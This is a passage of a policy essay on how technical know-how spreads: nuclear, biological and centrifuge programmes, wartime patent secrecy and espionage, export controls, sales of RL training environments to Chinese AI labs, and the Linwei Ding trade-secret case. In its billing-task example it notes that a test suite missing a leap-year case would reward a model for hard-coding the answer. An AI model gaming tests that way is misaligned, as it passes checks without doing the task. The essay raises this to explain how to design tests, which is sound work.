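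MacKenzie concedes that other countries' first nuclear tests all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that building a bomb requires years of apprenticeship. He also warns that some of the testimony about judgement came from people resisting a ban on nuclear testing, who had a reason to stress what only they could do. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, though nobody built it. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, accept that people willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude device reasonably quickly. Experience seems to matter most for advanced designs, where small errors can ruin the result.

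Biological weapons are harder to copy because the material is alive. In Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the clearest case is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it and sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in the protocols until a team of the original designers came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions, and their version differed from the original.

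Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a team also holds knowledge that no single member has in full, and that this knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. She adds in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that secret programmes learn slowly because they have to restrict who talks to whom. She found similar obstacles in South Africa's programme and in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese terrorist group. If she is right, a foreign government that hides its project from inspectors also makes it harder for its own scientists to teach one another, an obstacle that a commercial AI laboratory does not face.

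None of this stopped the Soviet Union, which eventually produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, as Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) note in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a discussion of Ouagrham-Gormley's book. Dennis expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but probably not to stop. The interview studies are therefore much stronger evidence that these obstacles delay programmes and raise their costs than that they prevent them from succeeding.

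### How centrifuges spread anyway

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed to separate its heavier and lighter isotopes. Governments have tried for decades to keep the machines and their components from countries that might build bombs. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that those controls are no longer effective. He finds that nearly every state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could block.

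Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his conclusion that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes his article's description of a plant that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build. It would fit in a school cafeteria, enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year and cost perhaps $20 million.

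Centrifuges had once depended on experienced people. Gernot Zippe had developed one in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, Americans persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. That work led to new generations of centrifuges in the United States and Europe. American officials soon worried about who else could build them. In a declassified report from that era, published by the National Security Archive (2012), a contractor judged that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build.

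According to Kemp, the technical barrier to building centrifuges disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge stayed the same, but ordinary machine tools and engineering skills improved. A government could have kept every drawing secret and still lost its lead, because each year it became easier for others to rediscover the design independently.

Kemp does see one remaining obstacle, which is that a state has to know how to run a research and development programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not run one. Dennis similarly doubts that anyone in Libya could have operated the complete weapons kit that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised its government. Kemp's evidence suggests that the specific skill can become common while the ability to organise people remains scarce, so it does not refute the studies of tacit knowledge. His count of successful programmes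 also cannot show how many years controls delayed those countries, or how many other governments never tried because the task looked too hard.

### What secrecy and spying did to industries

Interviews show why a transfer is difficult but cannot measure the effect across an economy. Two historical episodes left enough records for economists to try to measure it.

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross used patent records to compare fields that received many orders with fields that received few. Companies moved their patenting away from the heavily affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also made the inventions harder to sell and reduced later invention that built on them. However,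 the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

That last result concerns publication, and patent records cannot show whether German or Japanese engineers had the same idea or got it from a spy. Officials also concentrated the orders on fields such as radar and electronics, where military contracts were changing what companies did, so some of the later shift in patenting may have come from the end of the war rather than from the secrecy.

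East Germany's foreign intelligence service logged the material that informants sent from the West. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson (2020) matched the entries for 1970 to 1989 to particular industries. They found that the gap with West Germany in total factor productivity (how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital) narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information. They estimate that without the spying, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger.

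East Germany had one of the most productive spy services in the world, but its economy still could not compete with West Germany's. Most of the benefit from spying came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and industries already close to the West German level gained the most. Stepnogorsk had trouble for a related reason, since recipients need a good deal of skill to use a document.

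Glitz and Meyersson could not run an experiment, so some of the improvement they found may have come from funding rather than espionage. East German planners may have sent spies after the technology that they were also funding most generously. The result held when Glitz and Meyersson accounted for several other ways in which technology could have arrived. Productivity figures for a planned economy are also unreliable because officials set the prices.

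### What controls cost the country that imposes them

The stricter satellite rules of 1999 made it easier for foreign manufacturers to compete with American ones. When the Air Force and the Commerce Department later surveyed American space companies, the companies blamed the rules for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That figure may overstate the effect of the rules, because the companies wanted them loosened and demand for satellites had already slumped after the telecommunications crash at the start of the decade. European manufacturers were also improving for reasons unrelated to the rules. But Congress accepted the companies' complaint, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list.

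Controls on people are hard to enforce as well as costly. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the licensing of deemed exports. The Commerce Department had approved 822 deemed export licence applications in the 2001 fiscal year. It attached security conditions to almost all of these licences but did not regularly visit companies to check compliance. To find unlicensed releases, the department screened visa applications from abroad, but it had not screened thousands of applications from foreigners already in the country who wanted to change to a skilled-worker visa. It could not readily say what had happened to the 160 possible cases it had referred to its field offices.

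The department's own inspector general raised a different problem in 2004. Someone born in a restricted country could escape the rule by first becoming a citizen of an unrestricted one. He suggested basing the rule on country of birth instead. Universities and companies objected strongly, and BIS dropped the idea in 2006. These audits show that officials would probably miss many releases, but not how many took place or whether they did harm.

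Newer studies of the American controls on chips since 2019 have mixed results. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under controls. These suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, had trouble replacing them, and together lost about $130 billion in stock market value around the announcements. The paper also reports signs that Chinese companies responded by developing more technology themselves and buying from suppliers outside the United States.

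By 2023, SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was making fairly advanced processors for Huawei phones without the best foreign machines. One of its chief executives had worked for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and for Samsung. His experience probably helped, as did older foreign equipment, large state subsidies and parts that Chinese companies had stockpiled. Nobody can cleanly separate these causes, because the Chinese government increased its support while the United States tightened its controls. For example, a rise in Chinese chip patents could just as easily result from the subsidies as from the controls.

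Ouagrham-Gormley describes another effect, which would not show up in patent statistics. A programme that cannot buy the equipment it wants has to combine equipment from several sources, and the parts may not fit together. Its engineers then have to do extra research, which exposes gaps in what they know. Hardware controls can therefore make a lack of tacit knowledge more damaging.

### How far this carries over to AI

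Carrying out a large training run, like building a laser, takes skill that comes from practice, as the faults at Hugging Face and ByteDance showed. If most of the value lies in that skill, a government would gain more by limiting who may work for or advise a foreign developer than by guarding documents.

But AI engineers can gain experience much faster than bomb designers could. Nuclear tests were expensive and destroyed the instruments nearest to them, so designers learned from a few tests over many years. ByteDance's engineers could change their code and see the results many times a day. Training a weapons designer might take ten years, which is longer than large language models have existed. A foreign laboratory with plenty of chips can therefore rebuild much of the missing skill through its own trial and error.

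Unlike anthrax or a metal rotor, code can also be copied exactly. The recipient faces the kind of trouble Stepnogorsk had with local conditions mainly if it must use different chips, because its engineers then have to rewrite and retune the software.

AI systems now write much of the code at leading companies, and they can read error logs and suggest causes. They could reduce the need for specialist skill in cluster engineering, as standard equipment did for PCR, the method biologists use to copy DNA. Dennis recalls that each laboratory once needed a technician with "golden hands" to make PCR work, but now buys a machine and trains someone to use it. Public software for reinforcement learning already replaces some of the skill AI developers would otherwise need. If a coding model can supply the rest, a foreign company could obtain the skill by subscribing to a service, without hiring anyone.

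Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier in biology. She argues that a model's instructions are still only written information, and that an unskilled user cannot tell when they are wrong. Her objection is weaker for software, where a programmer can run a suggested fix at once and see whether it passes the tests. It applies more to very large training runs. Hugging Face had processed about a trillion tokens before its error became apparent, and a larger developer would lose far more money if it trusted a bad suggestion for as long.

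The recipient's existing skill matters at least as much as the technology. Leading Chinese developers already train large models, so they resemble the British defence laboratory that was months behind the Canadians, or the East German industries that gained most from stolen information. They could probably use a leaked recipe almost immediately. A government starting from nothing would be more like Libya and would need people to teach it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell by seven percentage points in thirteen months. This is consistent with Chinese developers being capable followers, but chips, money and distillation could all have contributed.

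A more direct test would copy Collins's method. Researchers could give two equally experienced teams the same training code and chips, and let only one team talk to the engineers who wrote the code. The extra time the other team needed would be a fair estimate of the delay that a control on people could achieve.

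## Training data, technical help and research that firms share lawfully

A foreign developer that lacks experience can hire people who have it, learn from its own mistakes, or buy some of that experience as training data. Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery, Turing and other American companies pay lawyers, bankers, doctors and programmers to set problems and judge answers, then sell the results to AI developers. Their customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In August 2026 Forbes reported that the companies also sell to China's largest AI laboratories. Most of these sales need no licence.

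### A bug, a test and a reward

Much of what the vendors now sell is reinforcement learning (RL) environments. According to Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, a vendor has to build the software in which the model acts, a set of tasks, and a checker that decides whether each attempt succeeded. A lot of this is routine programming, such as copying existing websites. AI companies pay others to do it for that reason, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*.

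Coding environments often start from real mistakes. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, vendors spend heavily on companies' code archives because they contain both bugs and the engineers' repairs. Suppose a company's billing program charged subscribers for 31 days in every month until an engineer fixed it. A vendor restores the code to the day before the fix and puts it on an isolated virtual computer. It adds an instruction to find out why February bills are too high, and a set of tests that the model cannot see. One test checks that a customer is billed for 28 days in February 2027, and another checks for 29 days in February 2028, a leap year. The rest check that whatever worked before still works. The model reads files, runs the program and edits the code. It scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

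The developer has the model attempt the task many times. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. One common training procedure subtracts this average from each score, which gives the successful attempts +0.75 and the others −0.25. It then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to repeat the steps in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat those in the others. If all eight attempts had succeeded, or all had failed, every difference would be zero and the model would have learned nothing. A task is therefore useful only if its difficulty is right for the particular model, which vendors find out by trying the task on that model.

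The expert's know-how is mostly in the choice of task and tests. A careless vendor that wrote only the 2027 test would reward a model for hard-coding 28 days in February. Someone who has maintained billing systems knows that people make this mistake, and adds a test for a leap year. But the environment contains none of the reasoning that led the original engineer to suspect the calendar code, so the model has to work that out itself. Some vendors also sell worked solutions written by experts, which include more of the reasoning.

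Office work is harder to score than code, so it needs more experts. Dagher reports that for one recent set of tests, Mercor assembled 256 professionals, including former consultants and bankers, with nearly 13 years' experience on average. They each spent five to ten days building simulated firms, complete with files and software. Together, that is five to ten working years. A buyer receives what those people could put into files in a week or two, a small part of what they had learned in their careers.

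### Practice material and the recipe

A developer would get little from an RL environment unless it already knew how to train a model with one. The buyer of the billing task would still need to know how to turn scores into changes to the weights, which other environments to combine it with, how long to train on each, and how to keep thousands of chips in use during training.

Vendors can still pass on some knowledge about methods. A developer can waste weeks on environments with broken software or tests that reward the wrong behaviour, so it helps to know which ones have worked for somebody else. ChinaTalk cites reports that Chinese laboratories buy the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI have bought. American laboratories may pay four or five times the normal price for exclusive use of an environment. Even then, the vendor's staff remember what went wrong while building it and can avoid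 the same mistakes for the next customer. Surge's website advertises environments by "the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

A vendor learns more from repeat orders than from one order. AI companies run experiments, see what their models still cannot do and return with new requests, so a vendor that serves several of them learns where each is weak and what it is trying next. Confidentiality agreements presumably stop the vendor from handing over a customer's specifications, but they can hardly stop its staff from using what they have learned to give better advice. This repeated contact is closer than a single sale to the long, active teaching that the Defense Science Board worried about in 1976. Vendors have much less contact with customers who buy standard datasets. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, an article in Forbes BiH, the Bosnian edition of Forbes, explains that vendors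 sell these datasets to many buyers at high profit margins.

### Where the $500 million comes from

Nearly every account of this trade repeats the estimate that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces it to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who gave it to Forbes based on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is therefore an informed guess that passed through several people in the trade, with no published accounts to support it. By September, Dagher was writing "over $500 million". The figure also covers data labelling of every kind, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that no source gives a separate estimate for RL environments.

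Figures for individual vendors allow a rough check. Forbes reported that Mercor earned about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. Since the company was growing quickly, more than half of that must have come in the second quarter, so its Chinese sales that quarter were between $6 million and $12 million, an annual rate of $25 million to $50 million. AfterQuery reportedly earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, about half of its total revenue. Together the two companies would account for roughly $75 million to $100 million a year. The other $400 million would have to come from Surge, Turing and smaller vendors, none of which has published its Chinese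 sales. Surge, which is worth about $25 billion, may be big enough to supply much of it.

Even if the full figure is right, Chinese laboratories are spending much less than American ones. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on this kind of data. Six Chinese laboratories would together spend half as much with American vendors as one leading laboratory spends in total. Hovde is also concerned that a foreign investor in a data company might gain access to valuable material without buying any.

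The vendors have confirmed almost nothing in public. Mercor declined to comment to Forbes, and AfterQuery and Surge said they do not disclose customers, but none of the three denied the business. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that none of the four main vendors answered the New York Post. Better evidence comes from documents obtained by Forbes, which show the vendors working with Chinese groups. Forbes named Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance. ChinaTalk saw data showing that Mercor had sold coding environments to Alibaba, and an unnamed person at a Chinese laboratory said the laboratory buys from Mercor. ChinaTalk's own evidence suggests only a possible link between Surge and Tencent. ChinaTalk counted at least nine vendors with Chinese customers.

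The trade also seems to be growing. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who know of Mercor's plan to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers. When vendors met Tencent, the company had already prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

### Most of it is legal

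BIS has not put RL environments on its control list, so a vendor can normally send an ordinary one to China without a licence. The Pentagon has put Tencent and Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, a label Tencent disputes. That list does not stop Surge from selling to them because, as the Atlantic Council explains, it restricts what the Defense Department buys.

The Justice Department's Data Security Program already forbids certain bulk sales of data to China, but it covers personal data, such as Americans' locations and genomes. Dagher quotes its exclusion for "data that does not relate to an individual", which applies even when the data is a trade secret. Training material such as a billing bug or a simulated bank falls under that exclusion because it does not relate to an individual.

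Zhipu, a reported customer of Surge, could be an exception. In a passage that Dagher quotes, SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that Surge sells environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, the name under which Zhipu now trades. BIS added Zhipu to the Commerce Department's Entity List in January 2025 and required a licence to supply it with anything subject to the EAR, including software that appears on no control list. If Surge sent Zhipu the files of an environment without a licence, it probably broke that rule. If Zhipu's model only used the environment on Surge's own servers, Surge could cite BIS's older opinions on cloud computing to argue that it had exported nothing. No public document shows what Surge delivered, if anything, or whether it had a licence.

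A sale could also fall under the rules because of its subject matter. A training environment for cybersecurity might include working attack code, which BIS could try to treat as intrusion software. ChinaTalk worries about coding and biology environments because training in them may also help a model find exploits or design pathogens, but it concludes that for now "almost everything is kosher".

Dagher writes that policymakers can stop the sales under an existing law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. Nobody has yet used the act to prohibit these sales, and doing so would require the president to sign a new order and the Justice Department to write a new rule.

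He thinks such a rule would be easier to enforce than limits on who may use a chatbot, because a data vendor has a handful of well-known customers instead of millions. He also thinks it would hurt, because few firms have the skill. By one industry count, four American companies hold more than 75 per cent of the market, and practitioners say managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. He accepts that some data would still reach China and would be content to raise Beijing's costs.

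Chinese developers do have other suppliers. Palazzolo, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, mentions that Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the business, has increasingly served Chinese model builders. An American rule would therefore leave them some supply unless allies adopted it too, though Appen may not offer environments as good as those of the leading American firms.

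### How much the purchases helped

SemiAnalysis, a well-informed firm, said it believed that access to Surge's environments had played a "huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Only the buyers could test this, by training the same base model with and without the purchased material and comparing the results.

Sean Cai, a consultant on AI data, told Forbes that much of the data behind American progress also ends up in Chinese laboratories. Forbes reports that this lets Chinese companies skip months of development. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, presents large gains on specialised tasks from modest computing power. If results like his hold for Chinese models, a few good training environments could be very valuable. However, Foody sells environments,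 and his results do not show how much more a Chinese company would gain by buying them than by building its own.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories save scarce computing power when they buy proven environments. It cites a study in which rollouts, the model's attempts at tasks, took more than 70 per cent of the time spent training in such environments. Rollouts need a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack. The argument is plausible, but a good environment saves only the rollouts that would have been wasted on a faulty one. Nobody has published the proportion wasted this way, but if it were a quarter, buying better environments would save a laboratory about 18 per cent of its training time at this stage.

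Both sides of the argument can quote Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked at the Allen Institute for AI and visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026. He told Forbes that data quality matters more than anything except computing power, and Dagher cites his surprise at finding "almost no data industry" in China. But the online digest bayesiansapien (2026) quotes him as saying that purchased data was often poor and that building environments in-house is often better. Researchers at these laboratories spend much of their time doing this, and ByteDance and Alibaba can afford their own labelling teams. If Lambert meant data from Chinese suppliers, its poor quality would explain why the laboratories turn to American ones. If he meant data from vendors in general, a ban on American sales would do less damage.

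### The argument in Washington

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, wants data companies to choose between government contracts and Chinese customers that the Pentagon has listed. Surge has done small projects for the Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July 2026. In October an advocacy group, Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, called for targeted limits on AI data sales to China. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) quotes the group describing the trade as "an apprenticeship conducted at machine scale". The comparison is only partly right, because a model in a training environment can practise thousands of times a day but may receive only a score, while an apprentice can ask why something failed.

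On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of an investigation they had begun in April. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) presents the investigation mainly as a study of how American companies come to use Chinese open-weight models. The report published by the House Homeland Security Committee also finds that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models". The committees took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. All three use Chinese models, so the inquiry was better placed to learn about that use than about data sales. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* counts 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. The chairmen arranged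 them under five headings. One covers penalties for "illicit extraction" from American models, but none mentions the lawful sale of data.

The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) has responded to the criticism with scorn. Its article *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) mocks American politicians, saying they cannot tolerate a company earning even 2 per cent of its revenue from China. It accuses them of trying to extend restrictions from chips to data and talent, but does not dispute that the sales take place.

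### Engineers who come with the chips

Chip companies also teach their customers, because a developer that gets more work out of a chip has more reason to buy that brand again. NVIDIA gives away software for training models, and its engineers help large customers use its products well.

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, citing NVIDIA's own records from 2024, that NVIDIA staff had helped the Chinese company DeepSeek train its models much more efficiently by designing algorithms, software and hardware use together. In the records, NVIDIA noted with pride that DeepSeek-V3 had needed only 2.788 million hours of chip time. The chips were H800s, which NVIDIA had made for the Chinese market and which the US government restricted in October 2023.

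Moolenaar alleged that China's military had since used DeepSeek's models, but acknowledged that there was no public sign of this at the time and that NVIDIA had treated DeepSeek as a legitimate commercial partner. NVIDIA replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that it would make no sense for that military to depend on American technology. In this reply, NVIDIA answered the point about military demand for chips but did not dispute the account of technical help.

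The help resembled what Loral's engineers gave a Chinese customer in 1996, when they worked through its problem and showed it how to find the answer. Loral needed State Department approval because advice on a rocket was a defence service. The dual-use rules have no general equivalent for advice on training a language model, although they can restrict support that a firm knows is for weapons programmes or military intelligence.

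It is hard to say how much DeepSeek gained, because its engineers were already very capable and the published extracts from NVIDIA's records do not separate their ideas from NVIDIA's. DeepSeek also soon made much of the result public, which let American developers study methods that NVIDIA may have helped to devise. Its December 2024 technical report gave the 2.788 million figure and described its efficiency techniques at length, and DeepSeek released some of the underlying software two months later.

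### Papers, downloads and a laboratory in Beijing

The procedure in the billing example compares each attempt with the average for its group. The Chinese firm DeepSeek published it in February 2024 under the name GRPO, and American developers, including the Olmo 3 team, have built on it. DeepSeek's models in turn rely on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Anyone could read either paper, and neither company needed an American export licence to publish.

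Open-weight releases reveal less of the training method but save the recipient more work. Anysphere built its flagship coding model on a base model from Moonshot, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Neither had to pay for the long first phase of training or learn how to run it. Chinese companies have benefited too, as when Alibaba built on the design of Meta's Llama. Publication therefore moves know-how both into and out of the United States, and an American rule could stop only the outward flow.

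China's government may in turn restrict what Chinese firms share abroad. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports that the commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of model weights and training data out of the country. Dagher cites the same talks as a sign that Beijing considers training data strategic. President Xi Jinping nonetheless reaffirmed his support for open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, so officials may restrict only the strongest models.

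Corporate laboratories abroad publish research and train people. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 four of its researchers published *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, which showed how to train much deeper networks by letting information skip some of the layers. Developers now use the idea in practically every large language model. An American company paid for the work, but the researchers did it in China and made it available to everyone. Current rules would also let an American parent company share most unpublished training methods with such a laboratory.

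The paper left out much of what its authors had learned about choosing experiments and recognising a promising result. Years after the paper became public, one of them, Xiangyu Zhang, became chief scientist of StepFun, the Chinese company that developed Step 3.5 Flash.

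## Know-how taken from AI companies by staff, theft and distillation

Data vendors sell to China and corporate laboratories publish by choice. Companies also lose know-how against their will, when an employee copies files or a competitor trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Export licensing does little about this, because people who take know-how without permission don't apply for licences. American companies and prosecutors have relied on trade-secret law, contracts and computer security instead.

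### The engineer who offered to rebuild Google's cluster

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files he took described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges concerned the hardware and software used to train models, rather than a finished model or a reinforcement learning recipe.

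The Wire China drew on the trial to reconstruct the thefts. Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. He began on 21 May 2022, the same month he first spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered him a job as chief technology officer. He eventually uploaded more than 14,000 pages, in which prosecutors identified 105 trade secrets.

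Google had guards, badge readers and software that logged certain data transfers, but the software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. Ding's way of copying also removed identifying details that the software relied on. Security staff noticed him only in early December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload, because some newer files contained information about colleagues, whom they suspected he was planning to recruit. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding, who was secretly in China, denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator then closed the case.

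Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented his start-up, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing. In one slide, he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform for Chinese conditions. Google suspended his access about an hour after the tip and referred him to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his home the next morning, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

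The files themselves probably didn't help anyone in China. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anybody, although he downloaded them to his own computer shortly before he resigned. A defence expert thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild the system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. The defence chose that witness, but Chinese companies had shown similar doubts about Ding himself. One turned him down for having too little experience with graphics chips. Technical staff at another warned that Google's engineers might adapt badly elsewhere because its system was so self-contained. A venture capital firm wanted much more detail on implementation before it could judge whether his plan would work. Collins had found similar obstacles with lasers.

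### Fourteen counts, then seven

Prosecutors charged Ding under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which contains two offences. Theft of trade secrets requires that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury took less than three hours to convict him on seven counts of each.

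Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions in August and upheld the others, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence did not show Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government "during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe", when Ding took the secrets. Much of the evidence about the state came from later, including Ding's meeting with a state-owned company in Shanghai and his application to a government talent programme, both in the last months of 2023. The judge also called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

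On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts his fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts it at $25,000.) The defence had argued for the standard range of zero to six months, saying that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Chhabria thought the range did not fully reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months after pleading guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, but the US Department of Justice said that the technology he stole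 was for detecting missiles.

The charges against Ding did not rely on export control law. Google would not have needed a deemed-export licence to show him its designs, because he had been a permanent resident since 2021. Sending some of the chip designs to China might have required a licence, but prosecutors who charge theft can do so without matching each document to an entry on the control list. They must prove that each document was secret, that its owner protected it, and that its secrecy made it valuable. Ding's lawyers contested this and argued that he had taken notes for his own career.

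The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (the investment firm that had hosted Ding's presentation) and three MiraclePlus affiliates. It used a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) records that the department had first applied the law that February, to a Russian and two companies. The measures may freeze the firms' American assets. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but The Wire China reports that Ding signed an agreement giving MiraclePlus 7 per cent. China's commerce ministry said that the country's progress in AI had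 nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### What an engineer may take to a new job

In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether he could tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding answered, partly correctly, that the documents were confidential but that "knowledge is not" once a person has left the job.

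The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over information that it has taken reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because competitors do not know it. The Act does not cover general skill and experience. An engineer who has learned to suspect the random seed when a training run lags may use that knowledge anywhere, including in Beijing, but she may not disclose her old employer's exact data mix, even from memory. The memory-chip process that a Samsung researcher allegedly copied out by hand was specific information of this kind.

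In practice the line is hard to enforce. If she tells her new team to start with 10 per cent computer code instead of 25, she may be repeating a secret, or she may have read the figure in Hugging Face's published account. Her old employer usually can't prevent this by stopping her from taking the job. The 2016 Act forbids judges to block someone from taking a job merely because of what she knows, and California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

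Even a company that can show that a departing employee copied its files may struggle to hold the new employer responsible. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain secrets about its Grok models and data centres. xAI had separately sued one engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI file a revised version. In her view, xAI had described misconduct by its former employees but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to steal or used what they took. Both companies were within reach of the same court, whereas a company suing a Chinese employer would have to make the same case with most of the witnesses and computers abroad.

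### What a student model learns

In distillation, a developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar ones. For example, the developer might ask a strong teacher why a billing program charges too much in February, and save the full answer. The student then learns to predict that answer one token at a time. If it gives the teacher's next token a probability of 5 per cent, training adjusts its weights to raise that probability. After training on many thousands of such answers, the student tends to break new problems into steps similar to the teacher's.

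Distillation can save a developer a lot of reinforcement learning. A model that fails every attempt at the billing task learns nothing from its scores, but a teacher model's worked answer gives it a successful attempt to imitate. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, so it needs fewer experts to write tests. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning. OpenAI keeps some of its models' reasoning hidden, and Lin reports that the company disrupted an attempt to extract this reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

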